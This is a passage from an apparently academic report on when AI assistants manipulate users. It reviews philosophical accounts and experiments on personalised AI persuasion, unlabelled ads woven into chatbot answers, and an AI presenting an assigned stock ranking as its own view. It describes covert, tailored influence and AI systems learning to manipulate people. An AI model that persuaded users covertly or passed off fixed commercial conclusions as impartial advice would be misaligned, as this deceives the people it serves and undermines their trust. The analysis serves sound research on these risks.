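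Massimo Renzo has a more careful version, in which a manipulator uses the target's reasoning instead of going around it. The manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. The surgeon's patient weighs the risk, but the surgeon has arranged for her to weigh it badly. The picture on a cigarette packet may do the opposite, by helping a smoker give the danger the weight she already thinks it deserves.

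It remains unclear whether the reasons that matter on this account are moral reasons, reasons of self-interest, or only those the person herself recognises. The answer matters a lot for Ines, because her reasons for picking a novel depend on how much she cares about solved endings, and an assistant may be able to change how much she cares.

### Inducing a mistake

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to norms, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs fall short of those norms. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant to the choice. This explains well how Iago manipulates Othello, since he gives Othello unwarranted suspicions and an irrational jealousy as well as a false belief.

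The account also covers manipulators who never lie. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who tells you about recent plane crashes to keep you from boarding a flight. The crashes happened, but you end up more afraid than the risk warrants. McKenna's historian, who reports only the facts that flatter his favourite figure, leaves his readers with a similar error.

Pressure is harder to explain in this way. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about what she wants, and her parents may give in without believing anything false. Noggle replies in a 2025 book that people who give in to manipulative pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. This fits another of the cases Klenk discusses, in which a man openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that she will lose a promotion to him. It fits the phone case less well, because after a month of nagging the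 parents may correctly judge that some peace is worth buying the phone.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the manipulator's own view determines what counts as a mistake. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty. Jason Hanna thinks the state must actually be faulty. The two versions usually give the same result for human manipulators. Iago, for example, knows that Desdemona is faithful, so both versions count him as a manipulator. They may give different results for an AI system. If the assistant has no view about which of Ines's beliefs are faulty, it can't manipulate her in Noggle's original sense, even if everything it tells her is false.

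### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, a person acts manipulatively if he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Even if the car salesman knows that the larger model suits the buyer's family, he acts manipulatively if he appeals to the buyer's pride without caring whether this shows the buyer why the car is suitable. The definition doesn't require secrecy or error, so it also applies to the marketers who target Zaire.

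Klenk first called this feature carelessness. He renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested someone lazy, and many manipulators plan in great detail. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They need not want anyone to believe a falsehood. They choose what to share for its effect, without considering whether it gives readers a reason to believe anything.

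Klenk's definition is broad. A father who gets his toddler into a coat by turning it into a race is manipulating her, and coercion can be a form of manipulation too. Klenk accepts this. He doesn't use the word as a criticism, and he suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible. His position is consistent, but it doesn't tell us when manipulation is wrong. This report treats manipulation as always wrongful, so indifference can be at most part of the test.

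### Four factors for AI systems

Barnhill has suggested that applied ethicists often don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. Carroll and colleagues take a similar approach to AI systems, and identify four factors that a definition might use. They are mainly concerned with systems that learn to manipulate people against their designers' wishes.

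| Factor | Meaning | Possible way to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Influencing people in this way would increase the system's reward in training | Draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions, through the person's mental state, to its reward | A system may never act on an incentive that it has |
| Intent | The behaviour comes from something like planning towards an objective | Change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts | Nobody agrees on what counts as planning |
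| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Ask users, or test how well they understand the system | The question may prompt a "yes", and even designers may not know |
| Harm | The person would have been better off if the system had not acted | Estimate how she would have changed without the system | Someone must decide which changes are bad and what "without the system" means |

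Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they don't think influence alone is enough. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence on users as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that a program choosing the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises exists to influence the pupil, and that someone could reasonably ask a recommender system to make them more interested in mathematics.

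Intent is useful because it excludes accidents. A system that is still learning may try actions almost at random, and one might happen to be covert and harmful. Carroll and colleagues think a definition would be too lax if it counted this as manipulation even when the system does not do it consistently. They therefore count a behaviour as intended if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective.

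We cannot easily find out whether a trained system intends to change a reader's mind. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. We can apply this definition to a route planner because programmers wrote down its goal and its map. A language model has no explicit list of goals and expectations. What it has learned about people is implicit in a very large set of numbers, and may not divide into beliefs and preferences as our descriptions of people do. Even if the model were planning to change a reader's mind, a researcher who inspected it might not recognise the plan.

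Suppose a company trains the assistant to sell books, and it gradually becomes more likely to mention night shifts when it recommends a title that pays commission. We could say that it has learned to target people when they are tired, or that it repeats wording that came before purchases in its training, and we would expect the same pitches under either description.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a procedure by Kenton and colleagues that might help. The procedure is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. If mentioning night shifts began to put readers off, and the assistant found another way to make the sale, this would be some evidence of a goal. But further training on sales would remove the unsuccessful wording whether or not the assistant plans anything, so the result might reflect what the training selects for and reveal little about the assistant's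 own aims.

Looking for intent in the system's designers doesn't always help either. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes an engineer who thought an algorithm would simply direct people to videos and adverts they were already interested in. The algorithm's effects look manipulative, but the engineer was not trying to manipulate anyone. One response is to drop the requirement of intent, and another is to say that machines only do something resembling manipulation. A third is to hold designers responsible if they did not take enough care to prevent such effects. Marcia Baron has argued that people, too, can manipulate through a mixture of aim and recklessness, without meaning to lead anyone astray. The third response seems the most useful in practice, because it is easier to investigate what a company checked than to establish intent in its model.

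### A truthful pitch built on real reasons

The hardest case for these tests is a pitch with nothing false in it. In the earlier worked example, Ines thought Book B, the experimental mystery, had a resolution of only 0.2. Suppose she was wrong and the true figure is 0.6, because the last chapter explains most of the crime. The publisher pays a commission on Book B, and the operator has already decided to promote it.

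The assistant tells Ines that the ending reveals who did it and why, so she should be able to sleep afterwards. Underneath, it gives a full description that includes the one subplot that stays open. It also discloses the commission and tells her that it used its notes on her. Ines takes the book because of the ending, and her view of it is now accurate.

The assistant hid nothing and exploited no obvious weakness. It gave Ines a reason, which she considered and acted on, and it corrected a mistake instead of causing one. By the standards of Susser, Renzo and Noggle, this is not manipulation. Carroll and colleagues could reasonably call it persuasion, since she knows about the influence and goes along with it.

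On Klenk's account, whether the pitch is manipulative depends on how the operator arrived at it. Suppose the software tried a thousand wordings on similar readers and kept the one that sold the most copies. It would have kept a misleading one if that had sold more, so this one is informative only by luck. Because the software chose the pitch without regard to Ines's reasons, the pitch was manipulative, even though a scrupulous assistant might have written the same words. In Claudia Mills's apt description, a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" rather than as justifications.

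Small changes to the pitch alter the other verdicts:

| Test | Everything disclosed | Commission and notes not disclosed | Open subplot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Not manipulation | Hidden, but a liking for solved endings is hardly a weakness | Manipulation if it exploits her trust or tiredness |
| Interfering with her response to reasons | Not manipulation | Depends on whether she would have judged the advice differently | Manipulation if deliberate |
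| Inducing a mistake | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the aim is for her to think the advice impartial | Manipulation if deliberate |
| Indifference to her reasons | Depends on how the operator chose the pitch | Same | Same |

A stricter rule would count even the fully disclosed pitch as improper. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for ideal persuasion in a democracy, one of which prohibits appealing to reasons that the persuader does not accept. Tailored arguments often do this. The pitch may appeal to the reader's need to recover from a night shift, which the assistant does not have, or to a liking for tidy endings, which the publisher may not share. But a vegetarian who tells a friend which restaurant does the best steak also breaks the rule without doing anything wrong. The rule makes more sense in politics, where people are arguing about a decision that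 will bind them all, than in matters of taste.

### The argument that the pitch is still wrong

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that rational persuasion can itself be pro tanto wrong. This means that there is a genuine moral objection to it, which other considerations may outweigh. They identify features that help to make manipulation and paternalism wrong, and argue that rational persuasion can have them too. They also think that online platforms are especially conducive to this wrong. An argument of this kind about Ines might run as follows:

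1. The operator decided that she should take Book B before considering whether it was the best book for her.
2. The assistant chose which true reasons to emphasise by how far they would move her towards that conclusion.
3. It knew much more about what moves her than she knew about its choices, so she could not properly correct for them.
4. The operator was therefore using her capacity to reason as a means to a sale.
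5. Using someone's reasoning in this way is pro tanto wrong, even if every reason given is true.

It follows that the pitch was pro tanto wrong.

The fixed conclusion is harmless by itself, since a barrister also knows what she will argue before she hears the evidence. It matters here because nothing about Ines could have led the assistant to recommend Book A, which still suits her better by 2.0 to 1.7. She should not treat its recommendation as evidence that Book B is the best choice, and the line about the commission gives her a chance to realise this.

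A one-sided choice of reasons can do more damage. Suppose the remark about the ending raises Ines's score for Book B by 0.8, and four other true remarks would change it by +0.4, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.5. If she takes in all five, the score goes from 0.9 to 1.7, the same as after the accurate pitch. If she takes in only the three favourable ones, it goes to 2.4, and Book B overtakes Book A although nobody has told her anything false. The full description underneath would correct this, but she has just worked a night shift and may not read it. Noggle could fairly say that her attention is then misdirected, so his test does apply. The argument is needed only where her final view of the book is accurate.

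The premise about unequal knowledge is stronger. Readers know that publishers praise their own books, so they discount the praise on a cover. Ines can't easily do this with a pitch that software selected for her, because she doesn't know what it left out or why it expected this reason to work. Even if it says that it used its notes, she still doesn't know how. She may also take the mention of her shifts as kindness. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may see a robot's personalised behaviour as caring, which could make them easier to influence. The paper is about physical robots, but the worry seems to apply to a chatty assistant as well.

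The weakest step is the claim that it is wrong to use Ines's reasoning as a means to a sale. Renzo says that manipulators put people's practical reasoning at the service of their own ends, but he is describing manipulators who lead people to respond badly to their reasons, and Ines has responded well to hers. Any shopkeeper who sells a customer a warm coat by explaining why it is warm also uses the customer's reasoning to make money.

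The usual reply builds on this point by arguing that if the premises show that the assistant acted wrongly, they seem to show the same about many decent people. A teacher who knows that a pupil loves football may explain probability with penalty kicks. She has fixed the conclusion in advance and chosen examples that will work on him, and she knows far more than he does. Friends and salespeople do similar things. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often valuable, and gives the example of courtship. Shlomo Cohen makes a similar point about the small manipulations that ease social awkwardness.

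The comparison is inexact. A good friend would withdraw her recommendation on learning that you would prefer another book, so she has not fixed the conclusion. The teacher has, but probability theory is true, and the pupil can learn to check it for himself. The salesman is the closest match, but his customers know that he is there to sell. Patricia Greenspan holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Ines may have mentioned her night shifts to the assistant because she thought it was advising her. In that case, the assistant's pitch could be a breach of trust even if the same pitch would be fair from a publisher's sales representative.

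The operator might add that an assistant has to mention some feature of a book first, so it may as well mention one that sells. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with an example. Passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump his rival out of the door on purpose so that she misses her interview.

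Scale is another difference. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2022) argue that objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation have more force against the whole structure of automated influence than against single interactions. They think the real problem is legitimacy. It is unremarkable for a salesman to choose his arguments to suit one customer, but a company that chooses which true arguments millions of people hear, using what they have told it about themselves, has a kind of power that no salesman has. We can reasonably ask what entitles the company to that power, even if no single pitch wrongs anybody.

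The argument therefore seems to succeed against an assistant that presents itself as an adviser, but seems much weaker against one that openly works as a salesman. Nobody could tell from the pitch alone which case applies, because both assistants would use the same words. How much such pitches influence people is a separate question that requires experiments.

### When a taste changes and no belief does

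In all these versions of the pitch, Ines has a view of Book B that can be right or wrong. Suppose instead that the assistant spends a year offering her slightly stranger novels each month and describes every one accurately. In January she prefers Book A. By December her weight on novelty has risen enough that she prefers Book B, as in the worked example, though she believes nothing false at either date.

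In January she had most reason to choose Book A and would have chosen it, but by December she has most reason to choose Book B, and she does. An account like Renzo's tests whether someone has interfered with her response to her reasons. The assistant has instead changed the reasons themselves, and she responds to them correctly throughout.

Noggle's account covers desires as well as beliefs, so he could say that her new desire is faulty. But this requires a standard for what she ought to want, and in matters of taste no option is simply correct. His norm about attention has the same problem. It is against paying too much attention to less relevant features, but how relevant novelty is to her choice depends on how much she cares about it, which is what has changed.

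Barnhill's version of the account may do better. She adds that the faulty state is typically, or probably in this context, not in the person's interest. If open endings keep Ines awake after work, her new taste is bad for her and we can object to it, but the objection is about lost sleep. If she moved to day work and slept well, the objection would no longer apply, even though the same sequence of books had changed her taste in the same way.

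Tests that do not rely on error still apply. The assistant may have hidden what it was doing, or it may have chosen the books without regard to whether they showed her anything worth liking in strange novels. But Zaire's case suggests that secrecy cannot be the whole problem. Zaire knew what the adverts were for, and they need not have told her anything untrue about prams, but how much she wanted a child began to change.

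Ashton and Franklin conclude that studying causes will never be enough to separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. They say we also need to know the person's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so he would welcome a system that gave him a taste for them. If Ines had asked for help in enjoying more demanding books, we would judge the assistant's year of work quite differently, though her wish might not be enough to make the new taste her own. Ashton and Franklin recognise that a system could get around their test by first changing someone's meta-preferences and then changing the preferences with that person's approval. They do not know how easy this would be.

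## What experiments show about personal knowledge and influence

How much we should worry about tailored arguments depends partly on how well they work. If the note about night shifts hardly affected which book Ines took, the operator would gain little by using it. Most research on personalised persuasion concerns political opinions, and several large studies in that area found that using personal data made arguments little or no more persuasive. An experiment on investment advice, which is more like the pitch for Book B, found a larger effect.

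### An AI that argued about shares

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) recruited 240 American adults who had invested in the stock market and asked them to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, but the researchers called them A, B and C and removed the names of their drugs. Participants could see each company's price history, financial figures, and written cases for and against investing in it. The researchers wanted a choice with no single correct answer, and they seem to have found one, since the participants' first rankings included all six possible orders.

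Participants then discussed the companies with an AI based on GPT-5.4. Before each conversation, the researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, rotating through the six orders regardless of what the participant thought. The AI presented this ranking as its own judgement. After sending at least five messages, participants could rank the companies again. They learned where the AI's ranking had come from only after the study.

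In every version, the AI had the participant's first ranking and stated reasons. It could use only facts the participant could also see. It always gave its full ranking first, then defended its top choice and compared the companies in pairs.

For half of the participants, the AI matched its manner of speaking to their answers on a personality questionnaire, so a very extraverted person might get exclamation marks and emojis. For half, chosen independently, it adapted the argument to their circumstances and values, so a participant could receive either adaptation, both or neither. For the second adaptation, the AI was given the participant's age group, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income and household, and their answers to a questionnaire about values. Every reply then had to connect the argument to at least one fact about the participant's life. A reply might include the phrase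 "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip" to describe what someone would prefer.

| Outcome | Argument not adapted | Argument adapted | Manner not adapted | Manner adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (places) | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Average change in ranking, in any direction (places) | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.28 | 1.45 |
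| Shift in stated likelihood of investing, towards the AI's view (points) | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| Feeling of having been influenced (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |

The researchers measured movement by adding up how many places the three companies moved towards the AI's order. Someone who began with B, A, C and adopted the AI's ranking of A, B, C would score 2, because two companies each moved one place.

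Adapting the argument roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move further towards the AI (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds less than doubles the chance. A participant who had a 40% chance of moving at least a certain distance when the AI didn't adapt its argument would have a 58% chance when it did.

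Adapting the AI's manner of speaking had no reliable effect on rankings. More people changed their ranking when the AI spoke in a matching style, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Average movement towards the AI hardly differed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports similar results from conversations about charitable giving, where an AI's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. However, participants in the stock experiment noticed the adapted style much less than the adapted arguments, so a more obvious style might have had more effect.

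Even the plainest AI was fairly persuasive. Of the participants who got neither adaptation, 26.7% changed their ranking.

### What the participants noticed

Participants could tell when the AI had adapted its argument. Their average agreement that it had tailored its advice to them rose from 3.39 to 5.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they felt more influenced. However, their ratings of how correct, trustworthy and intelligent the AI was did not detectably increase, and they were no more willing to use it again. They liked it slightly less, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

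Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is different from resisting it. This seems right, but the participants knew only that the AI was using facts about them, not that it had started from a fixed conclusion. If you believe that an adviser has considered your age and income and concluded that Company A suits you, it is reasonable to take the advice more seriously. But the AI would have used the same facts to recommend Company C if that had been next in the rotation. We can't tell from this experiment how people would have reacted if they had known this.

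Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling people that an AI had personalised a message did not eliminate its effect. Disclosure could still have weakened the effect, as Kaptein and Eckles claim it does for persuasion profiles.

Participants who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards it, partly because they had more room to move. They also judged its advice less correct. People with less investment experience felt more influenced than experienced investors did. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

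### How far the result goes

The investment ratings in the table fit badly with the other measures. Besides ranking the companies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each. These ratings moved towards the AI's view by about 27 points whether or not it had adapted its argument. If the adapted arguments had made people think much better of the company the AI favoured, the ratings should have moved further too. Participants may have seen some of the companies as nearly equal, so that a small change in opinion could reverse their order without changing either rating much.

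Adapting the argument increased the average change in ranking by 0.70 places, but average movement towards the AI's view by only 0.50 places, so some of the additional changes went in other directions. The adaptation seems to have made some people reconsider without persuading them to agree with the AI.

The experiment measured the additional effect of telling the AI about a person's circumstances and values. It does not show how much an AI gains from knowing someone's reasons, because the AI had those in every version. It also does not show which personal facts mattered, because the AI received all of them together. Participants had no money at stake, and they ranked the companies for the second time immediately after the conversation, with the transcript still on the screen.

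The result is hard to explain as a change in factual beliefs. A check of the transcripts using two language models found that the AI used about as much of the evidence with the adaptation as without it. The adapted argument probably worked by making some facts seem more important to the participant, the kind of change Dietrich and List describe. The researchers asked about participants' values only before the conversation, so we don't know whether the argument affected those values.

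### Adverts inside a chatbot's answers

The AI in the stock experiment argued openly for its ranking. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied a less visible kind of influence, in which a chatbot mentions products while helping with something else. The researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. As each person used it, the system inferred their demographics, interests and personality. It then picked a product related to the conversation and instructed the language model to work the product into its answer.

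Each of the 179 participants used an ordinary chatbot, one with unlabelled adverts, or one that marked answers containing adverts with a small "Sponsored" link. They spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals, writing a story and drafting a cover letter.

People rated the answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than the ordinary ones. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare answers with and without adverts, it gave the ones with adverts lower scores in every category. Most participants in the advert groups noticed brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One person writing a story noticed a mention of Marvel and thought it was simply relevant. Across the advert groups, 27 people asked the chatbot follow-up questions about the products.

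The label made people trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive, at least when they saw the label. About half of those who used the labelled version did not notice the link, and no more than four people clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot why it was mentioning a product, or told it to stop, than clicked on the link. When the researchers later asked about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative.

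Tang and colleagues' study is good evidence that people can miss adverts in a chatbot's answers. But it had no version with untargeted adverts, so we can't tell whether the personal profiles made any difference. It also did not measure purchases, and each combination of chatbot version and language model had only about 30 users.

Like the stock experiment, the study shows that user ratings are a poor way to detect influence. Adapted arguments changed people's rankings but barely changed their opinion of the AI, and unlabelled adverts made people rate the chatbot more highly.

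### Political experiments with small gains

Microtargeting means choosing messages for individuals or small groups using personal data. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political facts about a person and had it write a short message to persuade that person. Other participants received a message written for someone with different characteristics, or the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about the reader. The messages concerned digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy.

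Correctly targeted messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 6.20 for untargeted ones. The difference could have been due to chance, but it is no evidence that targeting helped. On China and NATO, the untargeted message did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not reliably help either.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for almost everybody, which would leave little to gain from tailoring it. GPT-4 may also have had inaccurate information about what particular groups believe, or may have treated everyone in a group alike and written messages that seemed stereotyped. The study tested only one model and one way of prompting it. After the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against overinterpreting the result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply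 to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that it did not rule out AI making personalised persuasion more effective.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages about controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

A much larger project, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), produced a more precise estimate. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The simplest of several ways of personalising the conversations was to give the model the person's initial opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their written reasons for it. The researchers also trained models on data that included people's demographics and politics.

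Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point. By comparison, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use moral reframing, which means presenting a case in terms of the listener's own moral values, worked less well than the basic instruction.

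The written explanations are the closest thing in these experiments to the note on Ines, because they give the model a person's own account of their reasons, so it matters that they added so little. But the conversations averaged seven turns, and in that time people could have given a model without the explanation much of the same information. The experiment may therefore have compared giving the model someone's reasons at the start with giving it those reasons during the conversation.

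### Persuasion without a personal profile

AI systems can be very persuasive without a profile of the person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

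The researchers then gave the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage over them only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much opinions changed. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the people being persuaded could hardly tell them apart.

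The human persuaders said that in most conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or listening and asking open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. This doesn't show that values are useless in persuasion, because the persuaders chose their own approach, and those who relied on facts may have differed in other ways.

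It is unclear why the number of claims matters so much. One explanation the researchers consider is that someone who hears more arguments is more likely to hear the one they find most convincing. If so, making many arguments is partly a substitute for knowing the person. An assistant that already knew which argument would convince someone could leave out the other 36 arguments.

This possibility matters more for novels than for policy, because there are fewer facts to give about a novel. It's hard to think of 37 checkable claims about a detective story, and Ines would not want to read that many.

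### Why the results differ

Some studies found that personal data made AI more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had demographic information about the person it was debating, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two-thirds of trials, according to the summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), people rated AI-tailored political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality than when they didn't. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another.

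| Study | Subject | Personal data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Shares | Circumstances and values, on top of stated reasons | Same AI with stated reasons only | 59.2% against 35.0% changed their ranking |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debates | Demographics | Human opponents | More persuasive in about two-thirds of trials |
| Simchon and colleagues | Political adverts | Personality | Mismatched adverts | Higher ratings of persuasiveness |
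| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Donations | Personalised appeals | Generic appeals | Gain in one of two studies |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Political messages | Demographics and politics | Untargeted messages | No reliable difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Political messages | Customised to the reader | Generic message | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political conversations | Opinions and reasons, sometimes demographics | AI without personal data | Gain of 0.43 points |

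The studies disagree partly because of what they compare. An AI with personal data can beat a human opponent because it argues well even without the data. Comparing a matching message with a mismatched one can also exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because a mismatched message may do worse than a generic one. The falsely personalised donation appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, correctly targeted messages moved opinions by 4.83 points and messages aimed at the wrong kind of person moved them by 3.12, but untargeted messages had the highest average. Comparing only the two targeted groups would therefore make targeting look effective. These figures also suggest that an operator with a wrong note about Ines might do better to ignore it.

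The kind of personal data may also matter. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework that Teeny and Matz have proposed for comparing studies of personalised persuasion. They think demographics may be too broad to be very useful, and that more precise information about someone's values and preferences should work better. Without it, an advertiser might show a commercial for a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan who can't stand dragons and elves. Their view would help explain why Rahman and colleagues, who used values, found a larger effect than Hackenburg and Margetts did, but not why people's own reasons added so little in the 2025 political conversations.

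A better explanation may be that personal facts were more relevant to choosing shares than to forming a view on NATO. An investor has good reason to consider how soon they will need their money and how much they could afford to lose. Their age and income have much less to do with whether NATO deserves support. Participants had also known about the anonymised companies for only a few minutes, whereas many participants had probably held opinions about NATO for years.

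The results may also conflict less than they appear to. The political experiments measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. On the comparable scale in the stock experiment, adapting the argument made no detectable difference either, and the effect appeared only in the rankings. With 240 people, the stock experiment could not have detected a gain as small as 0.43 points, so its results are compatible with a small effect on ratings as well as a larger one on rankings.

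These explanations are still guesses, because the studies differ in too many ways, including the generation of language model they used. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) offers little help, because only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly personalised the messages. Most of the evidence also comes from surveys and controlled experiments. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, by Amieur, Roussillon and Goga, describes the effectiveness of these systems in real-world settings as largely unexplored.

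For Ines, choosing a novel seems more like choosing shares than forming a political opinion. Her night shifts directly affect which book would suit her, and she has no settled view of a book she has never heard of. The note might therefore help a persuader more than the political results suggest, but someone would have to test this with books.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured what people thought or chose within minutes. In the 2025 political study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

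In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their study with the debaters by asking 2,782 participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They had also compared the AI with professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised much more at the time, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

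These figures are for AI persuasion in general, and do not show whether the effects of arguments based on personal data last longer than those of generic ones. Rahman and colleagues mention one encouraging case, in which conversations with an AI that adapted its arguments to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for two months. But this may not apply to tastes, such as a new enjoyment of strange novels, because someone who learns that a factual belief is false has a reason not to return to it, and a new taste comes with no similar reason to keep it.

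Single conversations are also a poor model of an assistant that someone uses every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that we don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or add to them. Their participants talked to strangers, and the researchers note that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective. An assistant that has recommended books to Ines for a year may influence her more like a friend than a stranger. Matching someone's manner of speaking might also take longer to have an effect than the ten minutes Rahman and colleagues allowed.

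### Measuring a change of taste

A changed choice is much easier to measure than a changed taste. In the worked example, the pitch and the higher weight on novelty each made Ines more likely to accept Book B. The operator would see more sales either way and could not tell from them whether her taste had changed.

To find out, we could offer her another very novel book with no resolution and describe it plainly. She would be more likely than before to accept it only if she now gave more weight to novelty. We would have to wait a while before making the offer, because drawing someone's attention to novelty can make them give it more weight for an evening. We would also need a comparable group of readers without the assistant as a baseline.

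None of the experiments above did all this. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rank the same three companies again, without offering new ones. Tang and colleagues measured reactions to adverts but not whether people later wanted different kinds of products. The long follow-ups in the political studies had comparison groups but measured opinions on policy.

Field experiments on recommenders come closer to measuring taste, because they record what people choose in ordinary life. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) describes an experiment on Spotify in which some users received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while others received podcasts that were popular in their demographic group. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%, but reduced the variety of podcasts each person listened to by about 12%. They also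 appeared to change what people played from parts of the app that the experiment had not altered.

That last result is the most relevant here because it suggests that recommendations can affect choices beyond the recommended list. It does not show that tastes changed. A person may play a podcast again because it is familiar or because they want to hear the next episode, without having come to prefer that kind of podcast. The recommendations were also still running, so the experiment could not show what people would choose after the recommendations stopped. Everyone received recommendations of some kind, so there was no baseline without them.

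Music, video and shopping services have years of records of what people chose, but these records alone do not show whether recommendations changed people's tastes. Suppose a service recommends gentler music to a listener each year, and each year she listens to gentler music. The recommendations may have changed her taste, or her taste may have changed as she got older and the recommendations followed. To separate these explanations, the service would have to vary recommendations at random for a long time, then offer everyone the same neutral selection and see what they picked. A company has little commercial reason to do this, because some customers would get recommendations that it expects them to like less.

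Simulations can cover decades, but the researcher has to decide in advance how simulated tastes respond to recommendations. Laboratory experiments on anchoring and choice blindness involve real people and come closer to measuring preference itself, but usually over much shorter periods.

No long experiment has yet varied what a system like Ines's assistant records about its users. One group of readers could use an assistant that records only which books they liked, while another group's assistant also records why. After a year, both groups would choose from the same plainly described books without help. A difference between the groups would show that recording reasons had changed what people chose for themselves. The researchers would also have to ask readers at the start how they wanted their tastes to develop, because the final choices would not show whether anyone had wanted the change.

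## When a taste counts as a person's own

Even if somebody ran that year-long experiment and found that the assistant had changed what its readers liked, we would not know whether the change had done them any good. The company could point out that its readers now enjoy the books they get. A critic could answer that the assistant had taught them to enjoy those books, so their enjoyment proves very little. Economists had much the same argument about advertising more than sixty years ago.

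### Wants that production creates

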